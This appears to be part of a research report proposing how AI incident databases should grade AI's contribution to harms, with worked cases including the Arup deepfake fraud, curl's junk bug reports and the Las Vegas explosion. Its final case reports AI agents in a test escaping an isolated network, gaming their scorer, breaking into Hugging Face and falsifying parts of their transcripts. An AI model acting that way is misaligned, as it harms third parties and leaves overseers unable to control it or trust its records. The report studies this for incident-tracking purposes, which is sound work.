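Even a perfect log can't show what the ring would have done without a chatbot, and this will become harder to estimate as people forget how they worked before. An editor in 2026 can still find gangs that wrote their own messages a few years ago for comparison. By 2040, AI may be so widely used that its contribution to a crime is as hard to isolate as electricity's contribution to a burglary. Editors would then have to grade most ordinary uses "unknown" and keep "material" and "decisive" for cases where AI did something unusual. The scheme is therefore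 most useful while people are still adopting the technology.

### Records as blame

Some people will read a record that a chatbot contributed to a fraud as an accusation against its provider. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong argument for why that could be unfair. They point out that the malicious part of a phishing email is the web page or attachment it leads to. The chatbot is never given that part, so it could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They conclude that the main defences against misuse must lie outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

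The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* extends the argument to regulation, objecting that limits on what AI companies may release put the burden on toolmakers rather than the people who do the harm. A database that lists thousands of frauds under the names of chatbots could add to the pressure for such limits.

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives a possible reason to object to the label "AI-enabled". It accepts that bioterrorists will probably find some use for language models, but says this doesn't make bioterrorism an AI risk, any more than online information makes it an internet risk. It argues that reframing existing risks as AI risks is counterproductive, because the best defences, such as restricting dangerous materials, work with or without AI.

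Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that sometimes it makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or setting where people use it, so blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The writer Derek Thompson, whom Kapoor and Narayanan answer in their essay on government intervention, thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because even its developers don't know what dangers will emerge. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves allow exceptions. They want models to refuse to generate child sexual abuse material, since it's harmful whatever anyone does with it, and they think developers have a moral obligation to bear some of the costs of misuse.

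Editors can record which step of a crime AI was used for without settling this dispute. Banks and email companies need that information if the best defences lie with them, and model developers need to know which requests led to harm if some defences belong in the model. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is a good reason to record the step. They complain of "a striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers actually use AI, and support requirements to report adverse events. They also call AIID valuable, while noting that it depends on what becomes news.

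The more practical worry is that readers may not keep contribution and blame apart. Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested something close to this in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, with British and American volunteers. In one story, a user told an AI to make money by hacking bank accounts, and it did. On scales from 0 to 100, participants gave the user 82 for causing the losses and 87 for blame, and gave the AI 62 for causation and 47 for blame, so they separated the two to some extent.

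In another version, the developer had discovered in testing that the AI could attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants said the developer caused the hack about as much as the malicious user did, but was less to blame. They also thought the developer was better able to foresee the outcome than the user. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants may have meant the developer could foresee what the AI was capable of, not this particular hack. This is another reason for editors to grade only how foreseeable the kind of act was.

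This result probably overstates how harshly readers would judge an ordinary provider, because the developer in the story had knowingly taken a serious risk and the AI did the hacking itself, whereas the ring's chatbot only wrote messages. Adding the developer to the story slightly lowered participants' ratings of the malicious user, so prominently naming the provider in a record might take a little attention away from the criminal.

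A disclaimer on each record would help only a little. Databases would do better not to publish rankings of providers, because the provider at the top might be the one that investigated misuse most thoroughly and disclosed the most, and the ranking would discourage it from doing so again. Charts by step and by type of harm would be more useful to defenders and much less misleading.

### Too many reports

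If evidence of use and harm is enough to admit a case, editors could receive far more cases than they can handle. The FBI alone received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, about 14 times as many as all the incidents in AIID. At half an hour each, coding them would take one person more than five years. Sidhu and colleagues write that a wider duty to report puts more work on everyone, but that some harms look insignificant one at a time and become severe only in aggregate.

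Editors can reduce the work by recording a campaign as one incident, as AIID already does, and by using aggregate entries for common crimes. For the rest, they could code a random sample. Suppose editors draw 300 of the FBI's complaints, which would take about a month, and grade AI's contribution as material or decisive in 90 of them. The true share among all the complaints is then probably between 25 and 35 per cent, or roughly 5,600 to 7,800 cases. This would be much more informative than 22,364 records with nothing but a mark for AI. (It would cover only complaints that mention AI, and many would lack the detail for a grade.)

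Language models are now good enough to do much of the first coding, with people checking the results. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), a test of a classification for AI security incidents, three people labelled five incidents. On average, the labels they shared made up 0.71 of all the labels they used. ChatGPT's overlap with the human coders was about 0.55. Two years later, Allmendinger and colleagues' model agreed closely with a human coder, though the task and measure were different.

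### Counting the same victim twice

One of the ring's victims could appear in a police complaint, in AIID's record of the ring and in the bank's estimate of extra fraud, so adding the three totals would count her three times.

The simplest protection against double counting is never to add events to aggregates. Each aggregate entry should state the place, period and type of harm it covers, and editors should link it to every event that falls within it. If analysts estimate that AI caused 450 extra frauds in one country in a month, and the database has 12 decisive cases from the same country and month, the estimate is still 450. The 12 cases are examples of the 450 and help to explain how they happened. In crime statistics, too, an AI-enabled fraud belongs in the ordinary fraud total.

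Duplicate events are harder to avoid. Allmendinger and colleagues tell their coders to keep two records separate if they are unsure whether both describe the same incident, because a wrong merge would erase an incident, whereas a missed merge only leaves a duplicate. This is sensible for events, since an editor can still merge the records later. For aggregate estimates, it is safer to assume that they overlap. If a bank and a police force both estimate the extra fraud in one city, a reader should use only one of the estimates unless someone can show that they cover different victims.

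### Testing the scheme

Before any database adopts these fields, two coders should apply them independently to the same sample. Two hundred cases would be a reasonable start, perhaps 150 from existing databases and 50 that editors had rejected, to test the admission rule as well. The organisers should fix the sample in advance so that nobody can drop difficult cases.

The coders shouldn't see each other's answers. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, a second person reviewed all 487 records, which is more checking than most databases do, but the reviewer could see the existing labels. Such a review works well for catching mistakes, but it doesn't reliably show whether two people would reach the same answer separately.

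*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) is a better model for the procedure. It sorted 156 technical failures by cause. Two engineers first labelled about a fifth of them, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the rules. After five engineers had labelled the whole set, the researchers had 31 incidents labelled again and found a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.89. With so few incidents, the true figure could be between 0.75 and 1. Choosing among four technical causes was also probably easier than judging what a criminal would have done without AI.

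The results should include agreement for each field, because an average can hide low agreement on one of them. When Allmendinger and colleagues compared two models on a fixed 10% of their incidents, kappa was 0.86 to 0.92 for the provider but 0.66 to 0.84 for the deployer, who is often the intervening actor in an enabling harm. In the test with three human coders, the largest disagreements were about harm, and two of the coders had much less background in the subject than the third. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples reduce such differences but never eliminate them.

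The field for how much difference AI made will probably be the least reliable. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* warns that incident reports rarely contain consistent enough detail for fine-grained coding. If coders can't reliably tell the four grades apart, editors should merge them into two, split between "small" and "material". The decision rules depend only on that split, so two coders who disagree about whether the difference was "material" or "decisive" would still agree that AI contributed.

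Coders can also agree almost perfectly while learning almost nothing, for example if both answer "unknown" for 190 of the 200 cases. The test should therefore report how often coders mark each field "unknown". If they mark the difference that AI made as unknown in nearly every case, the sources contain too little information, and rewriting the definitions won't help.

Agreement between coders also doesn't show that they are right. To check their accuracy, they could grade AI's contribution to a set of frauds using only the first news stories, while other coders graded the same frauds from the court records, including any chatbot logs. If cases graded "small" from the news were often graded "material" from the court records, editors would know that records based on early news understate AI's contribution, and roughly by how much.

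## The criteria applied to five cases

Nobody has run that test yet, but five cases are enough to show which fields are easy to fill in and which ones people will dispute. Four of the cases are real. The phishing campaign is hypothetical, since AI companies seldom publish enough about the victims of a single campaign to grade it. The last case, in which AI agents broke into a company's servers by themselves, is a control. If it qualified as an enabling harm, the criteria would be flawed.

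Two of the cases are older than the reporting laws, and one happened in Hong Kong, so the legal answers below treat each case as if it happened in the EU or California today. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers none of them, because it doesn't take effect until December 2027 and none of these AI systems falls under the Act's list of high-risk uses. That leaves Article 55, which applies to the most capable general-purpose models, and California's SB 53.

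### A fake video meeting at Arup

At the start of 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call on which all the other participants, who appeared to be the firm's chief financial officer and several colleagues, were fake. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported that, according to a police superintendent, the scammers had found video and audio of the real people on YouTube and used deepfake technology to imitate their voices. The employee had been suspicious at first, according to Fortune (2024), but he put his doubts aside and sent the fraudsters HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) in 15 transfers.

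The police didn't name the company. Arup identified itself that May and confirmed that the fraud had involved fake voices and images, according to MyJoyOnline. The AI Incident Database lists the case as Incident 634, *Alleged Deepfake CFO Scam Reportedly Costs Multinational Engineering Firm Arup $25 Million*, with 30 reports attached. One of them is CPO Magazine's *Hong Kong Video Deepfake Scam Nets HK$200 Million* (2024), which calls it easily the most ambitious deepfake scam yet.

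Most of the fields are easy to fill in. The AI made content and contacted the victim. The harm was a single event with one victim, which didn't use the AI. The intervening actor is unknown, as the police had arrested nobody when they described the case. This kind of act was already documented, because thieves had previously cloned executives' voices for phone calls.

The evidence is slightly harder to label. It's a forensic trace if the police examined a recording of the call, and an inference if they relied on the employee's account and the real executives' denials. Either would be enough to admit the case.

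I'd expect most coders to grade the difference AI made as decisive.

Without the deepfake video call, the criminals' next-best option was an email or an ordinary phone call from "the chief financial officer", and the employee was already suspicious. But criminals were stealing large sums by email long before deepfakes, so a cautious coder could choose "material". The employee could probably settle this by explaining what changed his mind. The video call was decisive if seeing familiar faces persuaded him, but it may have made little difference if he had decided to pay before he joined.

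California would not require any provider to report the fraud, because the loss was about a fortieth of the $1 billion threshold and people were running the theft. Article 55 probably wouldn't require a report either. The police haven't publicly identified the deepfake tool, which may not have been a general-purpose model, and Arup said that none of its internal systems were compromised, so this wasn't a cybersecurity breach.

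### A phishing campaign in a provider's misuse report

Suppose a chatbot's provider announces that it has banned a group for writing phishing emails. It describes the group's requests, quotes two of the emails and names the country where the group seems to be based. It doesn't know who received the emails or whether anyone lost money.

The evidence of AI use is better than in the Arup case because the provider has a log. The chatbot made content, the group is "described", and people had used chatbots for phishing many times before. But the harm is unknown. The difference the AI made is also unknown, because the log doesn't show how the group worked before it had a chatbot.

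The admission rule requires evidence of harm, so an editor can't admit the case yet. AIID might apply a looser standard. Atherton and McGregor allow a scam incident to begin when someone deploys deceptive AI-generated material against a target, before any money changes hands. But they still require harm or a credible near harm, and two draft emails in a provider's log don't show that the group sent anything.

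A bolder coder might infer that somebody must have paid. Whether she is right depends heavily on the number of emails. If one recipient in 500 pays, and each decides independently, the chance that nobody paid is

(499 / 500)^number of recipients

With 500 recipients, that's about 37 per cent, so the inference would be weak. With 5,000 it's less than one in 20,000, and the coder could reasonably admit the case and mark the harm "estimated". (The one in 500 would need support too, preferably from a similar campaign.)

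An email company could search its records for the wording in the provider's log and count how many people received the emails. The bank could then check whether any of those customers had made an unusual payment, and nobody would need to publish their names. OpenAI's estimate that a fake dating service had defrauded hundreds of Indonesian men a month is enough to admit that case, even without a named victim.

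Neither law would require a report. The provider knows of no death, injury or breach, and a few hundred stolen payments would fall far below California's threshold.

### Junk vulnerability reports at curl

Curl is free software that transfers data over the internet. Outsiders report security flaws to its security team of seven, and in 2019 the project began paying for genuine reports. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that the project had paid more than $90,000 for 81 reports by July 2025. By then, only about 5 per cent of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine, and about 20 per cent were what Stenberg calls "AI slop". The project stopped paying for reports in January 2026.

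Each bad report did a small amount of damage. Three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on it, so it took the team 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Some of them had only about three hours a week for curl. In one week in July 2025, the team received eight reports.

This can happen without any AI system malfunctioning, although some probably did. A chatbot malfunctioned if someone asked it whether curl had a flaw and it invented one, but not if he asked it for an official-looking report so that he could claim a reward. The reporters' degree of malice also varied. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the notice ending the payments, in which the project blamed people who "make up" problems "in bad faith". Stenberg had earlier written that many reporters seemed to think they were helping. The reporters' prompts would settle whether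 there was a malfunction or malice, but the fields cover neither, so coders could disagree about both and still give the same grades.

AIID doesn't seem to have a record of the case. An editor could probably write one, since it concerns one project, an identifiable team and a programme that ended on a known date. The OECD's monitor covers curl and other organisations in an entry titled *AI-Generated Fake Reports Disrupt Bug Bounty Programs* (OECD, 2026). Its software labels the flood "direct harm", but the harm was indirect because a person had to submit each report.

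The evidence that reporters used AI is mostly inference from how they wrote. Stenberg tried requiring them to declare it on a form, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. The AI helped with two steps, gathering information and making content.

How much difference did AI make? A coder who counts only the obvious AI slop would see a fifth of the reports and might choose "small". But Stenberg also suspected AI in many reports where he couldn't be sure, so a comparison with earlier years is more informative. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), he writes that the number of reports in 2025 was more than double that of previous years, and that about 15 per cent had been genuine in 2024. That gives roughly the following weekly figures:

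| | Before | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 1 at most | 2 |
| Genuine reports | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Bad reports | 0.85 at most | 1.9 |

The relative risk of a bad report is then at least 1.9 / 0.85, or about 2.2, and the excess fraction is about 55 per cent. So more than half of the bad reports were extra, although only about a fifth of them were recognisably AI slop. It is safer to call AI's contribution "material" than "decisive", even though the figures taken at face value would support "decisive", because they are rough and more people may have heard about the rewards.

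By spring 2026 junk reports had stopped being a problem, but the reason is unclear. Ending the payments might have removed the incentive to send them. AI models had also improved, though, and almost every report now used AI. If junk reports also disappeared at a similar project that kept paying, better models were probably the reason.

The volume has since doubled again, and 15 to 16 per cent of the reports are genuine. Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that the project would accept no vulnerability reports during July. The new reports are still a lot of work, but the team had always wanted outsiders to find real flaws. An editor should therefore limit the aggregate entry to the bad reports of 2025 and early 2026. A separate event record for the end of the payments would be reasonable, as long as nobody adds the two together.

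Neither law comes close to requiring a report, because no provider's model caused a death, an injury or a breach. The lost hours matter a great deal to seven people, but they fall far below one law's $1 billion threshold.

### The Las Vegas explosion

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck just before it exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The police said he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack (Fortune, 2025). He had asked it about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had provided only publicly available information and warned against malicious activities, according to Domain-b's *Tesla Cybertruck blast in Las Vegas*.

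Incident 886 in the AI Incident Database (AIID) is titled *ChatGPT Reportedly Referenced During Las Vegas Cybertruck Explosion Planning*. Kevin McMahill, the Las Vegas sheriff, called the use of AI a "game-changer" (MPR News, 2025), but AIID's editors were more doubtful and wrote in a note on the record that the case may not pass the but-for test. They kept it because it was one of the first prominent cases linking generative AI to the planning of an attack.

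That was a sensible exception, but it means the case is in the database partly because it was famous. A less prominent attack with the same chatbot logs might have been left out. Both would meet the criteria, because there is a log and people were hurt, and each would then be graded on how much the AI contributed.

Automatic labels can also fit such a case badly. The software reasonably put it under "malicious actors", but labelled the main cause as AI and the intent as "unintentional". A researcher who searched for deliberate attacks by intent label would miss it. The incident is dated 27 December 2024, when Livelsberger consulted ChatGPT, so a chart by year would count the explosion on 1 January 2025 under 2024.

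The log provides enough evidence to fill in the evidence field. ChatGPT was used in the information-gathering step, and the intervening actor, Livelsberger, is named. "Predictable" fits better than "documented" because attackers had long looked things up online, but McMahill knew of no earlier case in the United States in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a device. The record lists seven injured people, and an editor should count them separately from Livelsberger, the user.

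"Small" is the best grade for the difference AI made, because a trained soldier could presumably have found general public information with a search engine, given some extra time. But the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) reported that experts disagreed about how significant ChatGPT's role was, and a coder who gave more weight to the sheriff's opinion might choose "material".

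The coder has to determine whether Livelsberger changed his plan because of something ChatGPT told him, which neither the sheriff's opinion nor OpenAI's statement establishes. His laptop, phone and watch might show this, but the police were still examining them a week after the explosion. The grade should be "none" if he had already looked up the same facts elsewhere, and "material" if an answer led him to do something more harmful than he had planned.

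California's law wouldn't require a report. Far fewer than 50 people were hurt, the attack involved none of the weapons that the law covers, and the exclusion for public information could also apply. Article 55 might require one, but this is doubtful. The only death was Livelsberger's own, from a gunshot before the explosion, so the requirement would depend on how serious the other injuries were and whether ChatGPT's answers had indirectly led to them.

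### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. The models had reduced safeguards for the test and were supposed to be on an isolated network (OpenAI, 2026). They found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face.

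METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. Within hours they worked out how to generate the correct answers, but they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built a check that read the transcripts.

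The harm was direct because no person decided to attack Hugging Face after the agents produced their output. OpenAI decided earlier to reduce the safeguards and run the test. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and attributes the attack to a malfunction.

The control reveals a gap in the criteria. The field for the intervening actor allows "named", "described" or "unknown", which all imply that there was one. It needs a fourth option, "none", to mark the harm as direct and exclude it from counts of enabling harms.

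An intervening actor is a person or an organisation, so none of the agents qualifies. That includes the agent that handed out hundreds of assignments, even though 9 of 30 agents in a random sample had worked on tasks that came from it, directly or through others. If one agent could be the intervening actor for another, almost any attack by a group of agents would count as indirect.

The AI gathered information for the act and then carried it out. Its contribution was decisive, though the comparison with the next-best means is a little artificial, since no person was trying to break into Hugging Face. The evidence is an unusually detailed log, with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. But METR estimates that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. All the falsification it saw was small-scale, but editors still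 can't assume that an AI agent's log is an accurate record of what the agent did.

Coders are most likely to disagree about whether people at OpenAI count as intervening actors. According to Mission Local, the company has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, but METR's investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July. Suppose an employee saw the attack on Hugging Face under way and let the test continue. One coder might list OpenAI as an intervening actor. Another would answer that the harm was still direct because the attack didn't need the employee to do anything. The second coder has the better argument, but the question arises only if an employee did see the attack, and OpenAI's internal alerts would show whether that happened.

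The AI Incident Database lists the case as Incident 1604, with OpenAI as both developer and deployer, and Hugging Face and OpenAI as the harmed parties. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face had to replace credentials, hire forensic specialists and report the attack to the police. OpenAI also found that the agents had used four accounts on other services: one to relay traffic, one to store data, and two that they only read from. The number of victims therefore depends on whether a coder counts those account holders.

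On 10 August, a California official told a state hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that all of the law's triggers require actual harm except one, which applies when a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

In July, Arnold and Llerena noted that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's report, published 16 days after the hearing, shows that they had tried. This makes the deception part of the trigger much easier to satisfy, but it doesn't show that the risk of a catastrophe had materially increased. The official's answer may still be right, but the question is worth asking again.

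The EU's position is also uncertain. Lawyers already disagreed about whether the harm was serious enough for Article 55, and TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* raises another doubt. The duty applies once a company has put a model on the market, but OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal one it never released. That argument seems weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved and which OpenAI distinguishes from its unreleased model.

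### The grades side by side

Where two grades are plausible, the table gives the likelier one first. "Documented" and "predictable" describe the kind of act.

| | Arup | Phishing campaign (hypothetical) | curl | Las Vegas | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AIID record** | 634 | None | None apparent | 886 | 1604 |
| **Report required in the EU?** | No | No | No | Doubtful | Disputed |
| **Report required in California?** | No | No | No | No | No, according to the state |
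| **Evidence of AI use** | Forensic trace or inference | Log | Inference | Log | Log |
| **Step** | Making content, contacting the victim | Making content | Gathering information, making content | Gathering information | Gathering information, carrying out the act |
| **Difference AI made** | Decisive, or material | Unknown | Material, or small | Small, or material | Decisive |
| **Intervening actor** | Unknown; documented | Described; documented | Unknown; documented | Named; predictable | None |
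| **Harm** | Event; one company | Unknown | Aggregate; a team of seven | Event; seven injured, and the user died | Event; Hugging Face, OpenAI and perhaps other account holders |
| **Confidence** | Harm known, difference estimated | AI use known, harm and difference unknown | Harm and difference estimated | AI use and harm known, difference estimated | AI use and difference known, number of victims estimated |
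| **Fact that would settle the main dispute** | What overcame the employee's doubts | How many people received the emails | Whether junk also fell at a project that kept paying | Whether an answer changed the plan | Whether staff saw the attack and let it continue |
| **Result** | AI contributed | Not admitted yet | AI contributed, in an aggregate entry | Admitted, but not counted as a contribution | Direct harm |
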